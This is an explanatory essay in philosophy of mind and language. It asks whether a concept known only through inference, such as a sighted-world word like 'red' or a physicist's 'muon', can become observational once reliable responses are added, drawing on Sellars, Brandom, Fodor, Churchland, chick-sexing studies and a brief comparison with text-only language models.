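# Can a concept learned only through inference become an observational concept once reliable responses are added?

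## What does it mean to hold a concept only by inference?

Inferentialism is a family of theories on which a word gets its meaning from its place in reasoning, which consists of what supports a claim containing the word and what that claim supports in turn. Wilfrid Sellars worked out an influential version in the 1950s, and Robert Brandom has since built it into a general account of language and thought. Words for things that people can see or hear are a difficult case for these theories. Someone who uses "and" correctly in arguments seems to understand it fully, but it is much less obvious that anyone could know what "red" means in that way.

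Suppose that Ruth, for whatever reason, has never picked out a red thing by sight. She has read a great deal about colours and talks about them with people who see them, and her reasoning about them is faultless. If a friend mentions that a scarf is scarlet, she concludes that it is red, and therefore coloured, and she will correct anyone who adds that it is green all over. But if someone puts a red scarf and a green one in front of her, she cannot tell which is which without a clue to reason from. Now suppose she becomes able to say "red" when, and only when, a red thing is there. Has she begun to observe that things are red, using a concept she held all along? Brandom thinks that speakers can come to use a concept in observation after holding it only by inference.

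### Inferential role

Ruth has mastered the inferential role of "red", which consists of what the claim that something is red follows from, what follows from it, and what it rules out. If something is scarlet, it is red, and if it is red, it is coloured and not green all over ("all over" is needed because a flag can be both red and green). In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom identifies grasping a concept with practical mastery of such connections. Ruth does not have to recite any rules, but she must be able to tell good inferences from bad ones as they come up.

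Few of these inferences are formal. "This is red, so it is coloured" is a good inference, but its form does not make it good, as the form of "p and q, so p" does. Sellars called such steps material inferences, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* he included the step from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet". He did not regard them as formal arguments with a missing premise. He thought the network of material inferences around an expression fixes its core meaning. It follows that nobody can have the concept red on its own, because having it requires some grasp of "coloured", "scarlet", "green" and many other concepts.

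In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom describes the web of inferences in terms of commitment, which is what a speaker is answerable for in making a claim, and entitlement, which is her right to make it. He imagines a game in which players assert sentences by adding counters to a personal score. A player who puts down "The swatch is red" ought to add "The swatch is coloured" as well, and she is committed to it even if she forgets or refuses. The other players can always ask her to show her entitlement by giving reasons. A person who merely guesses that the swatch is red has the commitment without the entitlement.

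These two notions are enough to define incompatibility. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. A muddled player can still assert both that a swatch is red and that it is green, but she cannot be entitled to both. We can then define a kind of entailment, in which one claim entails another if it is incompatible with everything the other is incompatible with. "The swatch is scarlet" entails "The swatch is red" in this sense, because it excludes everything that "The swatch is red" excludes, such as that the swatch is green, that it is blue, or that it has no colour at all. It also excludes some further claims, such as that the swatch is crimson.

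Brandom thinks a community decides how much of this a speaker must command before she counts as having the concept, and that there is no hidden boundary to discover. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, a chapter of *Tales of the Mighty Dead*, he compares two children who say "The house is on fire." Adults will not usually take a two-year-old to have claimed anything, but they may well take a five-year-old to have done so, and they show it by asking her how she knows and what they ought to do. Brandom likens deciding when to hold a speaker responsible to setting the age at which a signature binds someone to a thirty-year loan, even though some seventeen-year-olds understand the debt better than some twenty-two-year-olds.

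### Ways into language and out of it

Reasoning from claim to claim is only part of what people do with words. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) Sellars distinguished three kinds of transition:

- A language-entry transition goes from perception to a claim. A driver sees the traffic light and says "It's red."
- An intralinguistic transition goes from one claim to another, as when she concludes that she has to stop.
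- A language-exit transition goes from words to action. She resolves to brake, and brakes.

Ruth makes intralinguistic transitions with "red" correctly. She even has some exits, since if an electrician warns her that the red wire is live, she will ask him to disconnect it before she touches anything. She also has many other entries into language, such as reporting that the kettle is hot, that the dog is barking, or that her friend has just said something. But she lacks the entry for "red", because nothing about a red surface prompts her to say the word.

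Inferentialists themselves cannot dismiss this. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, point out that logical words are the approach's best examples, while "red" and "square" are the best examples for a rival, informational semantics, which explains meaning by lawlike correlations between words and things. They argue that anyone who wants to extend inferentialism to the whole of language has to count entry and exit rules among the "inferential" connections, because otherwise the reasoning might never connect to the world. Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), wrote that "red" needs the grammar of a predicate, but would not be the predicate it is unless its users tended to respond to red objects, in standard circumstances, with something like "This is red." Brandom also treats the circumstances in which people apply "red" without inference as a crucial element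 of its content. Whether Ruth shares her friends' concept or has only part of it therefore depends on how broadly one defines inferential role, and inferentialists of different grades define it differently.

### The parrot

Brandom's favourite illustration is the opposite case, a parrot that has the reliable responses but not the inferences. Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" in the presence of red things, under just the conditions in which a competent human observer would say it. The parrot and the observer would then share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, or "reliable responsive disposition" for short. This is a tendency to respond in a distinctive way to one kind of thing and not to others. Such dispositions are common. A thermostat has one, and so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others.

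The trained parrot does not understand what it utters. In Brandom's phrase, it gets "only to the vocal, not yet to the verbal". It does not treat red as entailing coloured, following from scarlet, or excluding green, so its squawk commits it to nothing and gives it no reason for anything else. A listener who knows how the bird was trained can still infer from the squawk that a red thing is near, as she might from the needle of a gauge, but the parrot does not make that inference.

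On what Brandom calls Sellars's two-ply account, observation requires both abilities. The observer must have a reliable disposition to respond, and her response must be a claim whose inferential role she has mastered. In 1956 Sellars rejected a simpler theory, on which "red" means red just because it functions grammatically as a predicate and red objects elicit it. He called this the "thermometer view", a name he borrowed from the philosopher H. H. Price, and replied that nobody understands "red" without a great deal of other knowledge, much of which empiricists had thought irrelevant to having so basic a concept.

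Philosophers in this tradition call an observer's claim a noninferential report, a label that describes only how the claim comes about. The red light prompts the driver to say that it is red, without her having to work it out. Her claim still gets its content from its links to other claims. Brandom concludes that no language could consist only of noninferential reports, because reports from which nothing followed would be mere noises, like a parrot's.

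### Brandom's claim

An observational concept is one that its user can apply in noninferential reports as well as in inference. A purely theoretical concept is one that its user can apply only as the conclusion of an inference. Both definitions concern how a person becomes entitled to apply the concept, and leave open what sort of thing the concept is about. In Brandom's example, astronomers first postulated Pluto to explain irregularities in Neptune's orbit, and could then make claims about it only by inference. Better telescopes later let them see and report it, which changed Pluto's relation to astronomers but not Pluto itself.

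"Theoretical" in this sense need not mean scientific, and a concept can have an inferential role without being theoretical. Sellars, as Brandom reads him, allows for a complete language without theoretical concepts, in which people could use every concept both to report and to reason. But he rules out any concept that has reporting uses and no inferential ones.

Brandom frames the distinction in terms of what "we" can do, and nobody could observe Pluto when astronomers first wrote about it. But Ruth lives among people who see red things every day, so "red" is observational for them but purely theoretical for her. Applying the distinction to individual speakers goes slightly beyond Brandom's text. We also have to decide how to classify hearsay. When a friend tells Ruth that the door is red, she comes to believe it by relying on him, and the door's colour prompts no response in her. It seems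 fairest to count this as inferential.

Sellars wanted to show that people might first have postulated thoughts and sense impressions as a theory to explain one another's behaviour, and only later have learned to report their own directly. Brandom draws a general principle from this account. A speaker may at first understand certain concepts "entirely" by knowing how to reason to and from them, and then "by the addition of suitable RDRDs come to be able to use them observationally". (RDRDs are reliable differential responsive dispositions.) Such observation may require instruments as well as good light, as when physicists report particles in a cloud chamber.

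In that formulation, "entirely" makes the claim strong, because it means that the speaker's grasp of the concept involves no observation before the change. "Suitable" makes the claim less precise, because it leaves open which dispositions qualify, and whether it matters how the speaker acquired them or what she knows about them.

The claim is also limited to converting one concept at a time, by a speaker who already uses others to observe, as Ruth does with "hot" and "barking". It is a separate question whether a whole system of concepts could begin without observation and acquire all its responses afterwards. Brandom accepts conversion but denies that a whole language could start out purely theoretical. These positions are consistent, because each concept a speaker converts may depend on others she already uses to observe.

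### Where language models come in

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its developers train it by adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing writing. To produce text, the program selects a probable token, appends it and repeats. A text-only model is trained only on text, not on images, sound or action. Many current chatbots also accept pictures, so text-only models are a purer case of inference without observation.

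A language model represents each word or passage as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words with similar uses, so "scarlet" ends up closer to "crimson" than to "Thursday". Engineers can connect the model to a vision encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings, so that a photograph of a red door can affect the words the model produces.

A text-only model may be in Ruth's position, with the inferential use of "red" and lacking only the response to red things. Or it may be an attempt at the whole system without observation, since it has no entries for heat or barking either. In the first case, Brandom's claim suggests that a vision encoder might supply what is missing. In the second, his denial applies, and there may be no concept for the encoder to convert.

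Some philosophers would reject both comparisons from the outset. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only when the right kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Among other replies, they reject the suggestion that conceptual roles alone could supply the meaning. Gomes and Shyam (2024), by contrast, challenge the slogan that these systems "can only predict next-tokens". They argue that, on plausible readings, the slogan does not imply any fundamental limit on cognition or on the connection between words and world, but they add that this establishes nothing positive about the abilities of present models.

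## How can a concept held only by inference come to be used in observation?

Brandom's main example is a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a box of vapour on the point of condensing, in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets. The particle is one that physicists used to call the mu meson and now call the muon. It resembles an electron but is about two hundred times heavier, and nobody could see one in the way that people see scarves. Brandom tells the story in a few lines, but it helps to spell out the steps:

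1. The physicist learns what follows from the presence of a muon and what supports it. If a muon is there, then something with an electric charge is there, it is much smaller than a finger, and it is not a proton. She also learns that a trail with a certain hook in it is good evidence of a muon. At this stage she has to reason: that trail is hooked, hooked trails in this chamber come from muons, so a muon went through.
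2. Her teachers train her to tell hooked trails from the rest, and correct her until she is seldom wrong.
3. With practice she stops reasoning. When the right sort of trail appears she says "mu meson" straight off, as a driver says "It's red" at the lights.
4. Her colleagues accept what she says as a premise. They write it in the log and draw conclusions from it, without asking her to derive it from the shape of the trail.

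On Brandom's reading of Sellars, a child usually first learns to say "green" when something green is in view, as a parrot could, and only later masters the inferences that make saying it a claim, whereas the physicist learns the inferences first. If observation requires only these two abilities, and a person can have either without the other, then she can acquire them in this order.

That argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject the two-ply account and say what else observation requires. This could be sensory experience or the observer's knowledge that she is reliable. Brandom himself adds, almost in passing, that reporters must know they are exercising such a disposition.

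The example is simpler than real physics. Most muons leave a thin, nearly straight trail that looks much like that of any other fast charged particle. Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer, who discovered the muon in the 1930s, had to measure how tracks curved in a magnetic field and how much energy the particles lost in crossing a metal plate. Perhaps nobody has ever had quite the disposition Brandom describes, but his argument requires only that somebody could acquire it.

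### Why does she report the particle and not the trail?

The muon knocks electrons off atoms in the gas, droplets condense around the charged atoms, light from the droplets enters the physicist's eye, an image forms on her retina, and she says "mu meson." When all goes well, her utterance covaries with every event in this chain. Her disposition to respond this way is therefore not enough to establish that she is reporting the muon. We could just as accurately describe it as a disposition to respond to hooked trails, or to retinal images of a certain shape.

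Brandom answers that the word's inferential role determines which link in the causal chain the physicist reports. If something is a mu meson, it follows that it is much smaller than a finger, but this does not follow if it is a hooked vapour trail. The physicist has reported a particle because the concept she applied has the consequences of "mu meson".

To test this, suppose a technician trained on the same chamber says "hooked trail" exactly when the physicist says "mu meson". One day some other particle leaves a trail of the same shape, and both of them speak. The technician is right, but the physicist is wrong and has to take her report back when they find out what happened. Since both responded to the same event, the difference between them must lie in what each is committed to and what would make each give up the report. That is a difference in inferential role, so Brandom seems to be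 right so far.

But inferential role explains less than his remark suggests. "Much smaller than a finger" rules out the trail only because "finger" and "smaller" already apply to things in the world. A single new word can rely on other words in this way, but not all words could have come to apply to things like this. The role also doesn't pick out a particular muon. Everything that the physicist can infer from "this is a muon" as a matter of its kind is equally true of a muon in the next building. Her report is about this muon because this one left the trail, so it seems fairer to say that the inferential role settles what kind of thing she is reporting and the causal chain settles which one.

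The answer is also only as precise as the concept's inferential role. A student might know only that muons are tiny charged particles found in showers of cosmic rays. Several other particles fit that description, so it is hard to see why his "muon" should report muons in particular, unless we let him rely on his teachers for the rest of the role.

Colour words are a harder test. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind who is sceptical of inferential accounts of meaning in general, points out in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) that the inferential roles of colour words tend to have the same structure. "Red" and "green" exclude each other, and each entails "coloured". He suggests that "white" gets its meaning from its association with white things. This brings back the problem of the chain, since anything associated with white things is also associated with the light coming off them and the images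 they produce on the retina.

Ruth, who has the inferences for "red" but not the response, knows that a red scarf stays red in a closed drawer and that two people can look at the same red door. Those inferences are enough to make her concept apply to a feature of scarves and doors rather than of anyone's retina. They do much less to solve the separate problem of making it a concept of red rather than green. For that she needs other kinds of inferences, such as that fresh blood and ripe tomatoes are red.

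### Does a challenge expose a hidden inference?

If a colleague doubts the physicist's report, the physicist will probably point to the chamber and say that there is a hooked trail. This answer does not by itself show that she had inferred the muon from the trail, too quickly to notice.

Brandom thinks that this confuses how a claim came about with how a person can defend it. If someone questions a speaker's report that something is red, she can answer that she is good at recognising red things in this sort of light and was disposed to call this one red, so it is probably red. But nobody would say that she had inferred its colour from facts about her own reliability. Similarly, when the physicist is questioned, she cites the trail because she is more reliable about hooked trails than about mu mesons, and because recognising a shape takes less training, so more people can check what she says.

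This shows that having an inference available does not prove that she made one. She may still have made one, though Brandom's story stipulates that her response is direct. If she said "mu meson" before she could have described the trail, that would be evidence of a direct response. We could also tell her that someone has rigged the chamber, so that today's hooked trails come from something else. If she had been reasoning from trail to particle, she should lose the inclination to say "mu meson" once she loses that premise. If she has acquired a direct response, the word should keep coming to mind, and she will have to stop herself from saying it.

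### Neptune, Pluto and two ways of knowing

If physicists can learn to report muons, then calling even a subatomic particle "theoretical" describes only how people know about it. Brandom calls the distinction between theoretical and observable objects methodological, not ontological. *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, which shares much of its text with his chapter, contrasts Sellars's view with instrumentalism, which holds that objects known only by inference differ in kind from objects that people perceive.

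Brandom says that, for Sellars, nothing real is unobservable in principle. This is his reply to the possible objection that muons differ from distant planets because a planet is merely out of range, while a muon could never be observed. People can observe whatever they can learn to respond to reliably with the right concept, and only experience will show how far that extends. Brandom accepts some surprising consequences, including that we can hear what a person means as well as the sounds she makes, and that someone who could reliably apply words for right and wrong without inference would be observing normative facts. Some readers will take the last consequence as a reason to doubt this definition of observation.

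Neptune is the best historical example. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and that September Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found it from Berlin, within a degree of the predicted place. Until then, Le Verrier and other astronomers had a concept of the planet but no observational response to it, so they could make claims about it only by inference. Galileo had drawn Neptune in his notebook in the winter of 1612–13, but he apparently took it for a star, so he was responding to the planet without having a concept of it.

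Even so, the famous first sighting of Neptune was partly an inference. Galle called out the stars he could see, d'Arrest checked them against a chart, and one was missing from it. They concluded that this was the planet, and the next night it had moved. Better instruments make new responses possible, but people still have to learn them. The telescope let Galle respond to Neptune, but recognizing it as Neptune without a chart would take practice.

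Brandom's own example, Pluto, is historically weaker. He traces the prediction to the orbit of Neptune, but Percival Lowell, who predicted a "Planet X", relied mainly on the motion of Uranus. Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930 fairly near one of the predicted positions, but it was not the planet Lowell had predicted. Pluto has only about one five-hundredth of Earth's mass, too little to have disturbed either planet noticeably. Planet X never existed, and the supposed irregularities largely vanished once astronomers had a better figure for Neptune's mass from the Voyager 2 probe.

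So Pluto, unlike Neptune, did not pass from being inferred to being observed. This does not damage Brandom's thesis, because he could have used Neptune as his example. But it does show that a concept can become observational only if something in the world fits it well enough for people to respond to, and nobody can tell from the inferences alone whether anything does.

### Can theory change what people perceive?

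Paul Churchland defended a bolder version of the idea in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979). He argued that an observation word gets its meaning from the network of beliefs around it, not from the sensation that prompts people to say it. If so, we could bring up children to observe in the vocabulary of modern physics. In a passage that Fodor quotes with strong disapproval, these children observe the light at sunset shifting towards longer wavelengths instead of seeing the sky redden. As the evening cools, they feel the molecular energy of things around them dwindle.

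Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, recalls a community from the same book that grew up with the false theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. When one of its members touches a simmering kettle, she judges at once that it has a high caloric pressure, just as we would judge that it is hot. Churchland does not count this as successful observation, because he requires that the feature exist and that the observer's senses respond to it reliably. Caloric, like Planet X, does not exist, so the community's judgments are systematically mistaken even though they are spontaneous and useful.

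Fodor's objection concerns how perception works. He writes partly in the voice of an imaginary Granny, who insists on a firm line between what people observe and what they infer. Fodor grants that perception involves something like inference. Many different arrangements of objects could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, so the visual system has to rely on background assumptions to settle on one. But he thinks the system can use only a small set of these assumptions and cannot draw on most of what the person believes. He calls such a system encapsulated.

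Fodor's main evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer. If knowing that the lines are equal cannot change how they look, knowing physics seems unlikely to change how a sunset looks. Fodor bets that "red" will turn out to be an observational word and "proton" will not. He allows that some of our ignorance is an accident of where we live, since we could observe Martian animals, if there are any, by going to Mars. But he thinks beliefs about light in the extreme ultraviolet have to be inferential for creatures with our eyes.

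On Fodor's view, the physicist's visual system gives her only a pale, bent line. She applies the concept "mu meson" at a later stage, when she compares what she sees with everything else she knows. Fodor reserves "observation" for how things look and counts the later stage as forming a belief.

Churchland replies that perception is more open than this. People who wear lenses that turn their view upside down adjust in little more than a week, and are briefly disoriented again when they take the lenses off. He adds that even the Müller-Lyer illusion is probably learned, because the usual explanation traces it to long practice in judging the size of things at different distances. He also denies that anyone thought adopting a belief would by itself change perception. Most first-year physics students memorise Newton's laws and go on seeing moving objects as they always did. The few who see them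 differently have spent a long time applying the laws.

Churchland's best example is the trained ear. Musicians learn to hear a note as middle C, and he thinks a person could learn just as easily to hear it as an oscillation of 262 cycles per second. Suppose she hears the hum of a passing car drop from 262 to 220 cycles per second. She can then estimate the car's speed, which she could not do if she heard only a falling note. The hum's true frequency is about halfway between, at 241, so the car's motion has shifted it by about 9 per cent. The car must therefore be moving at about 9 per cent of the speed of sound, or roughly 65 miles an hour.

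Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, is unimpressed by the evidence from lenses. A growing body has to keep readjusting hand-eye coordination, so he finds it unsurprising that this part of perception stays adjustable. He cites experiments in which subjects hardly adapted when they were wheeled around and could not act on what they saw. On music, he thinks Churchland has to prove three things: that training changes what musicians hear and not just what they know, that this comes from learning the theory rather than from listening to a lot of music, and that someone who learned acoustics instead would come to hear music in yet another way. Otherwise, the musician may only have learned new labels for what she always heard.

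Ishida and Tsugita point out in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness* that the debate has two dimensions, one concerning perceptual judgment and the other perceptual experience. Fodor seems to have the stronger argument about experience, because Churchland gives no clear case in which learning a scientific theory, rather than long practice with the senses, changed how something looked or sounded.

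But Brandom's claim is about judgment, and Fodor concedes nearly everything it needs. The cloud chamber need not look any different to the physicist after her training. Suppose a listener reliably labels a note "262 cycles per second" without inferring it, and can then work out the speed of the car. She has made a noninferential report in Brandom's sense, whether or not the note sounds the same to her as it always did. Churchland similarly says that even if theory cannot influence the senses at all, people can connect the senses' outputs to many different systems of concepts.

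Fodor could still insist that the labelling is a quick inference. He says this about reading, which he describes as making educated inferences from shapes that the eye can detect. But he also holds that detecting the shapes involves unconscious inference. If unconscious inference disqualifies "mu meson", it ought to disqualify "red" too, unless it matters that the processing for "red" happens inside the closed system. If it does matter, Fodor is distinguishing between parts of the mind, while Brandom is distinguishing claims that a person bases on other claims from those that she does not. These distinctions could both exist. Fodor accepts that working scientists' use of "observe" changes with their instruments, but he argues that there is also a second distinction that does not change.

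### Sorting day-old chicks

The sexing of newly hatched chicks may be the nearest thing to a real case in which people already understood a word, learned to apply it on sight, and left a record of how well they did. Egg producers want to discard the males before spending money on feed, but the obvious differences, such as the rooster's comb, appear only after about a month. Professionals look for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent, and they sort nearly a thousand chicks an hour with an accuracy above 98 per cent.

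In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) investigated what chick sexers had learned. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in fifty years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph in a set. They noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They then showed 18 photographs, nine of each sex, to 36 students and academics with no experience of chick sexing. After everyone had judged the photographs once, one group spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what to look for. According to the sheet, males would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and females would look flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. The other group had no instructions. Both groups then judged the photographs again in a new order, without feedback.

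| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the rules | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | – |

The novices did not really overtake the professionals, who averaged 24 years in the trade. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live birds, which they could press gently to make the bump stand out. Weighting the scores by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84.1 per cent and puts the instructed novices' at 89.8. The comparison group was also small. Biederman and Shiffrar give its size as half of 36 in one place and as 16 in another.

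The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual photographs rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests that the shape of the bump accounts for much of what the professionals can see in the photographs, though the two groups may arrive at their answers in different ways.

The novices were almost certainly inferring the chick's sex. They had a written rule, no time limit, and instructions to work carefully. They could find the bump, decide that it was round, and conclude that the chick was male. In a minute's reading, they had learned a new premise and where to apply it. They are at the first of the physicist's four steps, just after she has learned that hooked trails mean muons. Biederman and Shiffrar did not hurry them, distract them with a second task, or bring them back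 after a month of practice, so we can't tell whether or when they would have stopped reasoning from the rule.

The professionals look much more like the physicist at the end of her training. None of them remembered seeing a diagram like the one on the sheet. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked the results. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, and that they just see that a chick is male or female. A claim is a good candidate for a noninferential report when the speaker can't identify any premise for it. But people's accounts of their own thinking are weak evidence, and some of the professionals in the 1987 study said they were looking at the bump or matching the bird to a known type.

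Chick sexers also understand what they are saying. They know that a male will never lay an egg and is not worth feeding, and if two of them disagree about a bird, they can cut it open and look. By contrast, Brandom imagines that someone might train him to sort Toltec from Aztec potsherds into piles labelled "ping" and "pong" without his having either concept. Other people could then use him as a measuring device.

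This example still falls short of the strongest form of Brandom's claim, because nobody who learns to sex chicks starts with a purely theoretical concept of a male chicken. Anyone can recognise a rooster. The professionals have extended a concept they already used in observation to birds whose sex other people have to infer or wait to see. Their skill does show that training can produce a fast and very accurate response where there was none before, and that other people will then rely on it. At one hatchery in the 1960s, sexers earned one cent for each bird they got right and paid 35 cents for each mistake, so they needed an accuracy of about 97 per cent to break even. A novice using the sheet of rules, with an accuracy of 89.8 per cent, would have owed the hatchery about $2.67 for every hundred chicks.

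## When does a reliable response count as an observation report?

A hatchery that fines its chick sexers for mistakes also shows them how accurate they are. Suppose another hatchery pays a flat wage and never tells one sexer, Nell, whether she sorted her chicks correctly. Nell is as accurate as anyone, but she has no evidence that she is. When she looks at a chick and says "male", does she know that it is male, or is she only a reliable instrument for people who have seen the records? Ruth would face the same question if she acquired a response to red things before she had any reason to trust it.

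### Sellars's two conditions

In sections 35 to 37 of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars asked when a remark like "This is green" expresses observational knowledge. Expressing knowledge is a stricter standard than making a claim, since many claims people make on sight are false, or true by luck. He gave two conditions. First, the remark must be a reliable sign that something green is there, meaning the speaker tends to make it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. Second, she must know that such remarks are reliable signs in those conditions.

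A well-trained parrot could meet the first condition. Sellars added the second because he thought that a report must have authority and that the speaker must recognise this authority. A report has authority if one can infer from someone's making it that things are as she says. So, on his view, to report that something is green, a speaker needs the concept of green, the concept of saying "This is green", and some idea of which conditions count as standard. She does not have to make the inference each time she speaks, but she must be able to give it if asked.

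This seems to start a regress. She presumably learned that she is reliable from her record of saying "green" on Monday when the thing was green, and again on Tuesday. But to know on Monday that the thing was green, she had to observe it, and by the second condition she could do that only if she already knew that her reports were reliable. That knowledge would need a still earlier record, and so on, back to before she spoke her first word.

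Sellars replied that a person can now know facts about her past that she did not know at the time. As a small child she said "green" in front of green things, but none of those remarks expressed knowledge. Once she has the concepts, she can remember that she said "green" on those occasions and that something green was there. Her present knowledge then depends on past events but not on past knowledge, which stops the regress.

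But this only stops the regress from going back in time. Her memories need some authority too, and hardly anyone remembers learning the colours. Sellars accepted that general claims about reliability and particular observations support each other, and that we can question any of them but not all of them at once. This will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks each piece of knowledge must be justified before it can support another.

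Ruth's task is easier because "red" would not be her first observational concept. She can say "red" two hundred times and count how often she hears her friends agree.

### Can someone else supply the inference?

Brandom asks less of the speaker than Sellars does, as Čukljević (2021) explains in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge*. When Nell's manager says that she knows a chick is male, he takes her to be committed to its being male, takes her to be entitled to that commitment, and commits himself to it as well. Her entitlement may come from reasons she can give or from the manager's own inference, "Nell believes that this chick is male, so it is male." He doesn't have to put this inference into words. It is enough that he puts the chick in the males' crate on her say-so. Nell doesn't have to be able to make the inference herself, so she can know that the chick is male without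 knowing her own record.

Brandom's example is a chicken-sexer much like Nell, who knows neither what cues she uses nor whether she is reliable. In *Articulating Reasons* he repeats a story that chicken-sexers think they rely on sight but really rely on smell. This is hard to reconcile with Biederman and Shiffrar's study, in which professional sexers did well above chance on photographs. But the argument requires only a possible case, and the same book has a better one.

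An expert on Central American pottery finds herself believing, on sight, that one fragment is Toltec and another Aztec. She distrusts these impressions and will not publish anything until she has tested the fragments microscopically and chemically. Over the years, her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks they could reasonably say that she knew before the tests came back, although she did not know by Sellars's conditions.

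Each answer suits a different purpose. The colleagues want to know whether they can rely on her reports, and they can. Sellars is asking how far she can justify those reports herself, which before the tests is very little. Brandom also thinks that such cases must be exceptions in a community whose members mostly do give reasons, although Zalabardo (2017) argues in *Inferentialism and knowledge* that Brandom has not made a good case for this.

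John McDowell, a philosopher who thinks that seeing something can itself give a person a reason for her belief, objects that Nell's knowledge is not observational. Čukljević explains that, by McDowell's criterion, knowledge is inferential if we have to appeal to an inference to justify the belief. The manager has to infer the chick's sex from Nell's belief, so Nell's knowledge counts as inferential even though she inferred nothing. Brandom answered that he and McDowell were mostly disagreeing about words. Both can see that Nell reached her belief differently from someone who proves a theorem.

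Čukljević finds this too conciliatory. He thinks Brandom should say that Nell can know the chick is male even if nobody ever draws the inference about her, as long as somebody could. I doubt this helps much on its own, because the same inference can be good for one batch of birds and bad for another.

### Reliable among which things?

Suppose Ruth has now learned to call red things red on sight. She calls 95 per cent of red scarves "red" (her hit rate), but also 2 per cent of scarves that aren't red (her false-alarm rate). She looks at 10,000 scarves in each of two shops. Half the scarves in the first shop are red, and one in a hundred in the second.

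| | Half are red | One in a hundred is red |
|---|---|---|
| Red scarves she calls red | 4,750 of 5,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Other scarves she calls red | 100 of 5,000 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a scarf she calls red is red | 97.9% | 32.4% |
| Share of all scarves she gets right | 96.5% | 98.0% |

Ruth's eyes and training are the same in both shops. In the first, a customer who hears her say "red" can rely on it. In the second, her report is more likely to be false than true. She calls only 2 per cent of the other scarves red, but there are so many of them that she makes about two false reports for every true one. True and false reports would be equally common if about 2.1 per cent of the scarves were red. Her overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since it is higher in the second shop, where nearly all the scarves aren't red and she rarely calls them red.

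The false-alarm rate can change too. Perhaps Ruth calls a fifth of orange scarves red but never makes a mistake about any other colour. Her false-alarm rate is then 2 per cent if one in ten of the scarves that aren't red is orange, and 20 per cent if all of them are.

Brandom makes the same point with barns, in a passage that Zalabardo quotes. He starts from Alvin Goldman's case of a man who looks at a real barn and believes that it is one, in a county that also contains 999 painted fronts he could not tell from barns. Brandom adds that the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, that fakes predominate in the rest of the country, and that real barns may predominate in the world as a whole. To put rough numbers on this, suppose every county has a thousand barns or fronts, each of fifty states has a hundred counties, and only one in a thousand of those barns or fronts is real in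 the other states. Then what looks to him like a barn is a barn 0.1 per cent of the time in the county, 99 per cent in the state, and about 2 per cent in the country.

Brandom concludes that the people assessing the man choose which of these populations to use in judging whether he is reliable, and that nothing in the world makes one population the right choice. As Čukljević explains, someone who assumes that the man is in the county of fakes and someone who assumes only that he is somewhere in the state can reach different verdicts without contradicting each other. They are making different inferences, and adding a premise can make a good material inference bad.

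But this is not a free choice. A customer who knows he is in the second shop would be foolish to use the figures from the first.

Zalabardo thinks that objective probabilities can do more than Brandom allows. He asks how likely the man is to believe that there is a barn if there is one, and how likely he is not to believe it if there isn't. For Ruth, these probabilities are 95 per cent (her hit rate) and 98 per cent (one minus her false-alarm rate). Neither depends directly on how common red scarves are. If both probabilities are high enough, her true reports count as knowledge in both shops.

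Fake barns still lower the second figure, as orange scarves do for Ruth, so Zalabardo has to say which fakes count. He says that each fake counts according to how likely the man is to come across it. Fakes in the man's own county matter more only because he is more likely to come across them.

This greatly weakens the barn example. But how likely the man is to meet a fake depends on what we hold fixed about him. It may be very likely given that he lives in the county but very unlikely given that he is about to leave on a long holiday, so Brandom could ask which description to use. The customer in the second shop can also fairly complain if he buys the scarves Ruth calls red and two-thirds of them are some other colour. For someone who wants to use her reports as premises, the chance that they are true matters most, and training cannot determine that chance for every shop she might enter.

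### John in the tie shop

Ruth can at least learn when her response is wrong. Sellars illustrates this with a story that Brandom retells in stages. John works in a tie shop and can tell green ties from blue ones by looking. When the shop installs electric lights, he keeps calling blue ties green under them. He discovers his mistake when he and other people look at the ties outside.

John could not have discovered that he misjudges green under the indoor lights if his inclination to say "green" had been his only guide to a tie's colour. He also has his response in daylight, other people's judgments, and the belief that ties don't change colour when carried outside. After the discovery, he says, in effect, that he is inclined to call a tie under the lights green and would do so if he didn't know that he judges green poorly there. Later he learns to say "It looks green" instead.

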